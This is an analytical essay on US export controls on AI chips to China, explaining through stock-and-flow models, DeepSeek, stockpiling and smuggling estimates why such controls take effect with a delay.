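# Compute stock and compute flow: why chip export controls act with a delay

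## The argument that export controls need time to work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The policy rests on the view that computing power, or compute, largely determines what an AI developer can build, and that China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own. Whether the policy works became a public dispute in January 2025, centered on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

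DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball described it as the first to publicly match o1, the "reasoning" model of the US company OpenAI. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the release as "contrary to what export controls promised". RAND's *DeepSeek's Success Reveals the Need for Smarter U.S. Export Controls* (2025) reported that some critics went further, arguing that the controls had backfired and that Washington should lift them.

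Lennart Heim, then a compute policy researcher at the research institute RAND, and Sihao Huang, who had written on Beijing's plans for global AI governance, replied about a week after the release. Their essay *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) argued that hardware controls work with a time lag and "haven't yet had time to bite".

### Chips, licences, stocks and flows

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is what training and running a neural network require. Firms install these chips by the thousand in data centres. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim distinguished them from the chips in tanks and rockets, which are more like the chip in a washing machine. Three properties of AI chips matter for export controls: processing power (calculations per second), memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads and writes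 its memory) and interconnect speed (how fast chips pass data to each other). Training a large model depends heavily on processing power and interconnect speed. Deployment, which means running a trained model for users or to generate data for further training, depends more on memory.

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain places. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules for chips. It can review licence applications case by case or apply a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban in practice. Either way, the law restricts shipments, so a chip that Nvidia legally ships to a Chinese data centre in June keeps working even if the Bureau bans exports of that model in October.

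Suppose a taxi company has 1,000 cars, buys 200 a year and scraps 100. The 1,000 cars are its stock, and the 200 purchases a year are its flow. If the town bans it from buying more, all 1,000 cars are still on the road the next morning and passengers notice nothing. After one year the company has 900 cars instead of the 1,100 it would have had without the ban, and after three years it has 700 instead of 1,300. The ban stops the flow on the first day, but its effect on the stock takes years to build up.

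A country's compute stock, or installed base, is all the AI computing capacity its firms own and have in service at a given date. Its compute flow is the capacity added in a given period through imports, domestic production or smuggling. To measure a control's effect, one compares the stock with what it would have been without the control (the no-control path), rather than with last year's stock. China's stock can keep growing under the controls while falling further below that path.

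The terms "stock" and "flow" come from economics, not from Heim. He and Huang wrote of a "time lag" in their essay, and he wrote of "total compute" in a later one. He used the word "flow" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast from the summer of 2025, but he was talking about the ordinary traffic of chips from Taiwan to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, is closer to the present usage. It compares the "installed base of compute" in the US with the compute available to Chinese firms.

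### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: the first controls on AI chips for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) presented them as limits on buying and making high-end chips with military uses.
- October 2023: lower thresholds, which the Bureau announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). They ended sales of the A800 and H800, two chips that Nvidia had adapted for China.
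- December 2024: a ban on exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that leading AI chips need and that only three firms make at scale.
- January 2025: stricter duties for foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, the largest of them, had made AI chips that reached the Chinese company Huawei through a proxy.
- April 2025: a stop to sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. The administration reversed this in the summer, in return for a 15% fee.
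- December 2025 and January 2026: an opening for the much stronger H200. President Trump announced it in December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into law on 15 January by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: controls on remote access, meaning the renting of computing power in a data centre abroad without importing the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect.

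The US government has twice reopened a flow of chips it had closed, first with the H20 and then with the H200, so the controls have not tightened steadily. The January 2026 rule explicitly caps flow by limiting a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped of that chip to customers in the US.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reply to the critics runs like this:

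1. An export control stops new chips from arriving. It leaves installed chips in service.
2. Effective limits on AI chips began only in October 2023, because Chinese firms could legally buy the H800 until then.
3. In January 2025 Chinese labs were still running data centres they had built before the limits.
4. The real test comes when those data centres need expansion or replacement.
5. So a strong Chinese model in early 2025 does not show that the controls have failed.

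Heim and Huang assume the first premise and state the next three. The conclusion is slightly more general than theirs, which is that it was premature to call the controls ineffective.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by Gregory Allen of CSIS, gives good evidence for the October 2023 start date. The 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. US officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded only one threshold, and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile fall back on the V100, a model from 2017. They did not know that Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. Nvidia made a legal chip, the A800, by blowing fuses on its A100 to slow the interconnect without reducing processing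 power. The H800, a version of the newer H100, took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's sales to China came to more than $9 billion, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

If anything, October 2023 is too early a date from which to count the delay. The H20 arrived at the start of 2024, and on Heim's figures it has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but more memory bandwidth, which makes it poor for training but very good for deployment. China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Heim and Huang knew this and asked the government to deal with the H20. But in January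 2025 there was still hardly any limit on chips for deployment, so the delay could hardly have started.

The premise about older data centres is less certain, at least for DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on H800s, and this fits its engineering techniques, many of which make sense only when interconnect speed is limited. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any controls. This all matches what Heim and Huang describe. However, the consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, put DeepSeek's holdings of the H100 generation at about 50,000 chips: 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. The H20s cannot be older than 2024, and China could never legally buy the H100s. If seven H20s count as one H100, and an H800 roughly equals an H100 in processing power, the older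 H800s make up about two-fifths of the total and the H100s another two-fifths.

If those numbers are roughly right, R1 was a product of both the lag and leakage. Unlike the lag, leakage continues until someone stops it. Heim and Huang do say that the controls are far from perfect and mention credible reports of large-scale smuggling, but a reader could easily conclude from their essay that waiting would be enough.

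The claim about expansion and replacement is a forecast. Heim and Huang compared Chinese data centres of tens of thousands of chips with US ones of hundreds of thousands then under construction. They said the controls would matter a great deal if the next generation of frontier models needed 100,000 chips for training. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (Foundation for American Innovation, 30 January 2025) adds a second mechanism to the ageing of chips already in place. The 2023 threshold was roughly at the level of the H100. Nvidia's chips improve with every generation, so a fixed threshold bars China from more and more of what US firms can buy, without any new rule. This depends on the threshold staying fixed, but in January 2026 the US raised it to allow the H200.

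The conclusion seems right as far as it goes, since R1 was weak evidence against the controls. A good Chinese model could have appeared by that date whether or not the controls worked. By the same reasoning, early 2025 could offer little evidence for the controls, and their defenders were less careful about this. Heim and Huang wrote in the same essay that the controls already affected Chinese AI development. They relied mainly on DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the company's problem was never funding but the embargo on high-end chips. His statement is fair evidence that the embargo hindered DeepSeek. They also cited Liang for a fourfold "compute disadvantage", but in the passage they quote, he says that less efficient training and use of data mean needing four times the computing power for the same result. That is a difference in method and doesn't show how many chips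 DeepSeek had.

Allen's version of the argument puts more of the blame on the government. He attributes DeepSeek's success "in large part" to the lagging impact of the flawed 2022 rule, so in his account the lag comes mostly from chips that were sold legally for a year. He also separates two claims that critics tended to combine. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but thought the claim that leading AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips was simply wrong. An argument about delay can answer only the first claim, because if good models really did need few chips, the controls would not become effective with time.

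A July 2025 article in AI Frontiers accepts most of the facts behind this argument but remains unconvinced. It grants that the gap in chips might widen over the next year or two and that US models might pull ahead as a result, but notes that three years of benchmark results had suggested the US and China were fairly evenly matched.

### Total compute

Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably equal US ones that year, and argued that this would matter less than people thought. On this view, the controls protect the US lead in total compute more than the lead of one model over another, a claim that does not depend on the lag. Heim's January essay had already stated the idea briefly, so it was not a retreat after the fact.

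In Heim's comparison with factories, a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many of them cheaply or try out many designs at once. By DeepSeek's own figures, the final training run of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, about 0.6% of the 438 million that a fleet of 50,000 chips supplies when running all year. Even if failed experiments and preparatory work multiplied the total by ten, it would be around 6%. Most of the compute AI companies use, 60–80% by Heim and Huang's estimate, goes to deployment.

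A country with much less compute can therefore still afford a flagship model. It will have fewer companies at the frontier and fewer experiments under way, and it will serve fewer users. Heim asks readers to picture AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on the chips available to run them, and puts the US advantage at roughly ten to one. (A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a reprint of the essay, gives the US 77% of compute and China 12%, which is nearer six to one.)

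Judging export controls by total compute instead of by the quality of Chinese models changes what would count as failure. If the controls only need time to work, Chinese models should fall behind at some point. But on the total-compute view, the controls could still be worth keeping even if Chinese models catch up and stay level, provided that China's capacity to *use* AI stays far smaller. There is a real danger that defenders of the controls will switch between these arguments to dismiss bad news, first by saying it is too early to judge and later by saying that model quality is the wrong measure.

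How much a lead in total compute protects a country also depends on the threat. Heim and Huang concede in a footnote that a shortage of compute is a serious obstacle to uses like mass surveillance, which need deployment on a huge scale, but much less of an obstacle to applications with a single user. A government worried mainly about what a few people could do with one very capable model therefore gets little protection from such a lead.

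## How long the delay lasts

Heim and Huang wrote that the controls had not yet had time to have a noticeable effect, but did not estimate how long that would take. The delay depends mostly on how fast the country's compute stock would have grown without the control and how long developers need to turn new chips into a new model.

### The stock formula

Next year's stock equals this year's stock, less the share that firms retire, plus the year's additions:

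$$S_{t+1} = S_t - rS_t + A_t$$

$S_t$ is the stock at the start of year $t$, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power as a mix of AI chips). $r$ is the share of it that firms retire during the year, and $A_t$ is the year's compute flow. An export control directly affects only $A_t$.

Company accounts give a rough idea of $r$. In 2025 Meta spread the cost of its servers over five and a half years, and Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving quickly. If the stock isn't growing, lifetimes of five to five and a half years mean that 18–20% of it is retired each year.

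These are accounting lives, and a chip can run for longer. It usually becomes worth replacing because a better chip is available. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the calculating speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 to 1.67 years, depending on the number format, while their power consumption doubles only about every 15 years. A new chip therefore calculates 8 to 11 times as fast as a five-year-old one and uses about a quarter more power. Memory bandwidth doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so old chips hold their value better in deployment than in training. A firm under export controls may be unable to replace old chips that it would otherwise have good reason to scrap. The controls therefore probably lower $r$ in the target country, which lengthens the delay a little.

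But $r$ hardly matters while a stock is growing fast, because few of the chips are old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the capacity that firms added five years ago would be about 1% of what they add today.

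The growth of the total matters much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If a country that would otherwise have kept pace with the world had added no chips in 2025, it would have ended the year with a third of the stock it could have had.

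### A worked example

Suppose country A has 1,000 units of compute and country B has 100. Each would double its stock every year without export controls, and neither retires any compute. B would then add 100, 200 and 400 units over three years. If a control cuts those additions to a fifth, B adds 20, 40 and 80 units instead.

| Years after the control | A's stock | B's stock without the control | B's stock with the control | A's lead over B |
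|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | about 17 times |
| 2 | 4,000 | 400 | 160 | 25 times |
| 3 | 8,000 | 800 | 240 | about 33 times |

B's stock rises every year although the control is working. Its growth speeds up, from 20% in the first year to 33% and then 50%, so someone who looked only at B's figures would probably conclude that the control had failed.

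In general, if a fraction $f$ of the additions still gets through and the stock would otherwise multiply by $g$ each year, then after $n$ years B's stock, as a share of what it would have been, is

$$f + \frac{1-f}{g^n}$$

The $f$ term is the lasting effect, which leaves B with a fifth of the stock it would have had and A's lead level at 50 times. The other term is the protection B gets from its old chips, and it halves each time B's stock would have doubled. Faster growth therefore means a shorter delay. If both countries would triple their stocks each year, as the world did in 2025, A's lead reaches 21 times after one year and 35 after two, so two years have slightly more effect than three years in the table. If B's stock would not have grown at all, and its chips never wore out, the control would have no effect.

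The example assumes that B's firms would have kept pace with A's, which is doubtful for China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, recorded at the end of 2024, Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, said that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the US. He added that the big Chinese technology firms, except ByteDance, had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. If Chinese firms would have bought fewer chips even without the controls, the no-control path is lower and the controls explain less of the gap.

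$f$ also changes over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes to the US rules shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Such a change raises $f$, so A's lead levels off at a lower value.

### From chips to models

Buying and installing chips takes roughly 6 to 12 months, and developing a model on them takes roughly another 6 to 18. The first models that would have been better without a chip control therefore appear about 12 to 30 months after it. Deployment can suffer sooner because it only requires chips to be bought and installed.

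If we count from October 2023, when the effective limits on AI chips began, the window runs from October 2024 to April 2026. R1 appeared near its start, in January 2025. The first models affected by a control also show only a small part of its effect. In the example, A's lead reaches 33 times in the third year, but developers who start work that year release their models six to eighteen months later.

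Controls further up the supply chain take longer to have an effect, because the target country has other stocks to draw on first. A foundry that can't buy new machines keeps running the ones it has, just as a data centre keeps running its chips. A ban on chipmaking equipment first slows the growth of factory capacity, then the output of chips, then the growth of the compute stock, and finally progress in models. Rules made in 2025 might start to affect Chinese models around 2027 if they cover chips, but only around 2030 if they cover equipment. The later date assumes that chip production is affected by the late 2020s and models one or two years after that.

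High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably falls in between. A chip designer cut off from HBM can keep finishing chips until its stockpile runs out. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim expected an HBM ban to hurt deployment more than training.

These dates are educated guesses, but the one earlier case fits them fairly well. According to RAND, restrictions on sending China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips, began in 2018. By about 2023 it was clear that the lack of these machines was holding back SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC uses older machines that print each fine layer in several passes, which lowers its output and spoils more chips. Equipment controls therefore act slowly, but they reduce both the number of chips and their quality. Heim estimates that a foundry stuck at an older generation of manufacturing makes chips four to six times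 weaker.

### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

None of this protects a company that rents its chips. It has no stock of its own, so if the data centre closes its account, the company loses the computing power that day. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* (2023), Lennart Heim and Janet Egan told the US government that it could control cloud access more flexibly and precisely than physical chips.

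The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in a third country even if it could not import them.

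The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still controls chips rather than cloud services as such. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies there if they meet reporting requirements.

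Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of calculating speed. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A rented cluster of about 2,000 H800s, like the one DeepSeek used to train V3, would be more than two and a half times the limit. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds up the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network.

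The rule covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

Signed contracts don't seem to offer much protection. The 90-day requirement covers any data centre that wants to continue such a service, regardless of its contracts with customers. A contract that had not yet started on 19 November would fall under the provision on changes of use. There is a conditional 30-day grace period, but it is for chips already in transit.

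The penalty for existing services threatens the data centre's next purchase of chips. This gives an operator that plans to expand with US chips every year a strong reason to comply, but it matters much less to one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so some operators may challenge them. There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. The same chips can often train a language model, so the exception will need policing.

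Even so, the delay here is months rather than years. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries, and it could do that quickly. But it can't take away the models that Chinese companies have already trained on rented chips, because a trained model is a file that the customer can copy and keep.

### What a shortage hits first

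If Heim's comparison with factories holds, a chip shortage should reduce deployment and the number of competing labs before it stops any single training run. RAND adds that a firm with ten factories has lower unit costs than a firm with one, because it spreads its fixed costs over far more units.

For a rough estimate, suppose that training one leading model in the two-country example takes 1% of A's stock. At the start that is 10 units, or a tenth of B's stock. After three years it is 80 units. Without the control, B would have 800 units by then and the training run would still take a tenth of its stock, but with the control B has 240 units and the run takes a third.

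B still has enough compute for it. But if B's companies use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, the range Heim and Huang give for AI companies, they have 48 to 96 units left. That is enough for at most one leading lab, when B could otherwise have had two to four. To support a second lab, B would have to serve fewer users.

Heim made the same point without numbers in early 2025 on the podcast of Just Security, a law and policy site. He said that training one competitive model will always be easier than training ten and deploying them to billions of people. He also rejected the idea that the controls would take effect after two years and Chinese labs would then stop producing good models, so he did not expect the delay to end in a sudden collapse.

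Heim pointed to DeepSeek as an early sign of strain. For a time after R1's release, the company accepted new users only if they had a Chinese phone number, which Heim read as a shortage of chips for deployment. This is suggestive, but almost any company whose app suddenly became the most popular in the US would have run short of chips.

A shortage of chips for deployment can later become a shortage for training. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that a company that can serve only 1 million users instead of 10 million collects less data and earns less money, so it can buy fewer chips for its next model. Reasoning models make the shortage worse, since a model that thinks for ten seconds instead of one occupies the chips ten times as long. Miller thought the Chinese government might accept fewer consumer products and reserve its chips for robotics and industry. But he doubted this would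 work well, because AI companies learn so much from their consumer products.

Export controls could eventually limit single training runs too. The example assumes that each run uses 1% of A's stock. If that share rose above 2%, one run would eventually need more compute than B has in total. Heim said that leading systems at the end of 2024 used around 20,000 chips and that future ones might need millions. The size of a single site also matters, because training works best when the chips are close together. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers can link more chips to make up for weaker ones, but RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy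 and be harder to engineer.

### Does efficiency make up for missing chips?

Everything so far assumes that a country's AI capabilities depend on its compute stock. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) disputes this. It argues that US engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers have to find methods that need fewer. The controls may therefore speed up Chinese AI. Once China can make leading chips of its own, which Brookings considers inevitable, it will have both the chips and the better methods.

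*DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, the ChinaTalk edition of Heim and Huang's essay, distinguishes two effects of any gain in efficiency. The "access effect" is that a developer with few chips can now build what used to take many. The "performance effect" is that a developer with many chips can use the same method to build something better. Heim's example on the podcast was ImageNet, a test of sorting pictures into categories. Matching what was once the best score used to cost about $1,000 and now costs a few cents, but developers kept trying for higher scores.

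The example supports Heim and Huang's view as long as both countries share the efficiency gains. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so each chip can do about 23 times as much after three years. B's 240 units could then do what 5,400 units could at the start, far more than A's original 1,000. But A's 8,000 units have improved by the same factor, so A still has 33 times as much compute as B.

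To cancel the effect of the control, B would need efficiency gains that A did not get. It would have to halve its compute needs about every six months while A halved its own every eight, and it would have to keep its methods secret. DeepSeek published its methods in detail. US labs publish much less, so ideas now flow more easily from China to the US than the other way, except through theft. Some of DeepSeek's methods are of little use to US labs, but only because they work around the H800's slow interconnect.

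It is also unclear whether scarcity produced DeepSeek's methods. Heim argues that researchers usually find ways to save compute by running many experiments, which takes a lot of compute, and DeepSeek already had its A100s when the controls began. On the Just Security podcast, Lauren Wagner, a researcher and investor who had worked at Google and Meta, said that DeepSeek had about 150 people and gave them almost unlimited compute. A company that small can have far fewer chips than OpenAI and still have plenty for each researcher.

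Brookings has a stronger case if what matters is reaching a particular capability rather than being ahead. Heim accepts that any given capability gets easier to reach over time, and in the example the control may then delay B only a little. A's stock doubles every year and each unit becomes about 2.8 times as useful, so A's effective compute grows about 5.7 times a year. When A has 10 times as much compute as B, B has the effective compute that A had 16 months earlier. When A has 33 times as much, B is 24 months behind. Three years of a control that blocks four-fifths of B's new chips have therefore delayed B by about eight months. If B puts a little over three times as large a share of its stock into its best model as A does, that model is again only 16 months behind.

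## Buying early and the channels that stayed open

In the two-country example, country B does nothing until the control begins. Real buyers usually see a control coming, so they can front-load, or buy chips early enough that they arrive before the rule takes effect. They can also stockpile components and build chips from them later. Once the rule is in force, they can keep buying through any channel still open, legal or not.

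In the stock formula, buying early raises the stock on the day the control begins, and a reserve of components raises the yearly additions until the reserve runs out. While a channel stays open, it raises $f$, the share of additions that gets through.

The table below compares them. As before, B starts with 100 units and would double its stock every year without the control, which cuts its additions to a fifth. Under "early chips", B buys 100 extra units just before the control. Under "early parts", it buys the parts for 100 units and assembles half of them in each of the first two years. Under "wider leak", it buys nothing early, but two-fifths of its normal additions get through instead of one-fifth.

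| Years after the control | No control | Control only | Early chips | Early parts | Wider leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 220 | 170 | 140 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 260 | 260 | 220 |
| 3 | 800 | 240 | 340 | 340 | 380 |

If B buys chips early, it has more compute after one year than it would have had without any control, so the control seems to have done nothing. The shortfall appears in the second year, when B has 260 units instead of 400. After three years, A's lead is about 24 times, close to the 25 times it would have reached after two years if B had not bought early. Buying one year's worth of chips in advance therefore delays the control's effect by about a year.

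The advantage from early buying fades. The extra 100 units double B's stock at the start, but three years later they equal only an eighth of the stock B would have had without the control. A wider leak helps B less in the first year, but by the third it has given B more than either kind of early buying. It also halves A's long-run lead, from 50 times to 25. Early buying can mislead anyone who judges a control after a year, but leaks matter more to whether the control works in the long run.

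Early purchases may also leave A with fewer chips. CSIS points out that Nvidia has been able to sell every chip it can get made, so most chips that go to China would otherwise have gone to US customers. The effect is small in the example, because the 100 units double B's stock but equal only a tenth of A's.

### Chips that arrived before a ban

There is no public count of the A800s and H800s that Chinese firms bought before October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the preceding year provide a rough ceiling. They totaled $9 billion, which would equal about 360,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 per H100. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that the H800 was on sale for only about seven months.

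It is hard to say how much of this was front-loading, because Chinese firms had reason to fear a tighter rule but would have bought many of these chips anyway. While the two chips were legally available, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling because they were so close to the originals, according to reporting cited by CSIS.

The H20 is a clearer case, and it shows why orders and deliveries need to be counted separately. Shortly before the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than $16 billion of H20s on order, or about 1.3 million chips by IFP's estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports from the chip's introduction in 2024 until the ban at almost $18 billion, which is just under 1.5 million chips at the price implied by IFP's figures, about $12,000 each. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million of them in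 2024, which leaves fewer than half a million for early 2025. Even if all of those belonged to the $16 billion of orders, about two-thirds of the chips on order had not arrived when the ban came.

Epoch AI counts the H20s that reached China as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents because it compares chips by processing power. But IFP rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at running models, and by that measure the same chips are equal to about 1.75 million H100s. Totals based on processing power therefore greatly understate how much the H20 added to China's capacity to run models.

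### Stockpiled parts

Finished chips are poorly suited to stockpiling. Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that a chip stored for three years has about a quarter of the speed of a new one, and it does no work while in storage. Stored parts also become outdated, since their designs stay fixed while newer ones improve, but they let a country's own factories keep producing chips that they could not otherwise make.

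Huawei built up such a reserve of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. CSIS's government sources said TSMC had made more than 2 million of them for Huawei's shell companies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 2.9 million, and Heim gives about 3 million, equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s.

That probably overstates what they add to China's stock. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 3 million dies make at most 1.5 million chips. According to CSIS, about three-quarters survive the packaging process that joins dies and memory, and each 910C has about 60% of an H100's performance in deployment. The total is therefore the equivalent of about 675,000 H100s, or 450,000 if Huawei got only 2 million dies.

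The dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US had not restricted HBM sales to China as a whole in 2022 or 2023, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that Chinese firms could still acquire "massive volumes". News of a planned ban leaked in July 2024, according to Heim, or in August, according to CSIS, and the ban came in December. Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters story from 6 August, reported that Huawei, Baidu and some startups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM and had been buying more since early that year, before the leak. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024).

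Estimates of how long this reserve would last differ widely. CSIS's industry sources said that Huawei had enough for at least a year of planned production, while Heim wrote that Chinese firms had enough for "the next few years". Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives a SemiAnalysis estimate of 11.4 million stacks (single units of HBM) from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the number of chips Huawei could make from the two reserves is

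$$N = y \times \min\left(\frac{D}{2}, \frac{M}{8}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of dies, $M$ the number of memory stacks and $y$ the share of chips that survive packaging. With 2.9 million dies, 11.4 million stacks and a survival rate of three-quarters, $N$ is about 1.07 million. This is generous to Huawei, because other Chinese firms hold some of the memory.

The two reserves happen to match almost exactly. If SMIC now made another million dies, $N$ would not change, because there would be no memory to go with them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) accordingly named HBM as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. According to more of their figures, reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was projected to ship 805,000 in 2025, and the TSMC dies would run out within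 nine months. At 805,000 chips a year, parts for 1.07 million chips last about 16 months, which is much closer to CSIS's estimate than to Heim's.

Some Chinese companies also stockpiled machines, which, unlike a stockpile of dies, can go on producing for years. CSIS's sources described two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, that bought US equipment in case of future controls and never used some of it. SMIC acquired machines from them and from a Huawei factory in a deal completed in early 2025. It then expected to raise its output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from 20,000 a month to 50,000 by the end of the year.

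### Smuggling and the size of China's stock

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute, which implies a stock of 1.9 to 2 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports and domestic production account for the other 1.2 million or so.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the cases in indictments and news reports, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each sells, which gives about 700,000.

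The range is wide mainly because the detection rate is a guess. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with 25% as the middle value, based partly on evidence about tax evasion. The known cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but two of them account for about nine-tenths of that. One is an indictment over servers worth $2.5 billion, in which the allegations have not yet been proved. The other is a press investigation into a cloud company that seems to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres hold, though the missing chips may not have gone to China.

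Two earlier estimates fall in the same range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. They add less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS method.

Epoch AI's median estimates have smuggling growing from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If these are roughly right, about a quarter of China's stock at the end of 2025 had arrived illegally during that year. Heim wrote in an April 2025 essay that the TSMC dies dwarf even the highest estimates of smuggled chips, but on Epoch AI's figures the two now look similar in size.

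The same figures give a rough value for $f$. Since 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, that stock was about 22 million at the end of 2025, and about 15 million of it was new that year. If Chinese firms would have bought a fifth of the new capacity without controls, they would have bought 3 million, and smuggling alone replaced about a sixth of that. China also has legal imports and its own production, so the example's assumption that a fifth gets through is probably too low.

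Smuggling grew partly in response to the controls. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the months after the April 2025 H20 ban. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the processing power of the H20s on order. The ban still reduced the total flow, because the smuggled chips replaced only part of that order and some of them would have come in anyway.

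### Orders, licences and deliveries of the H200

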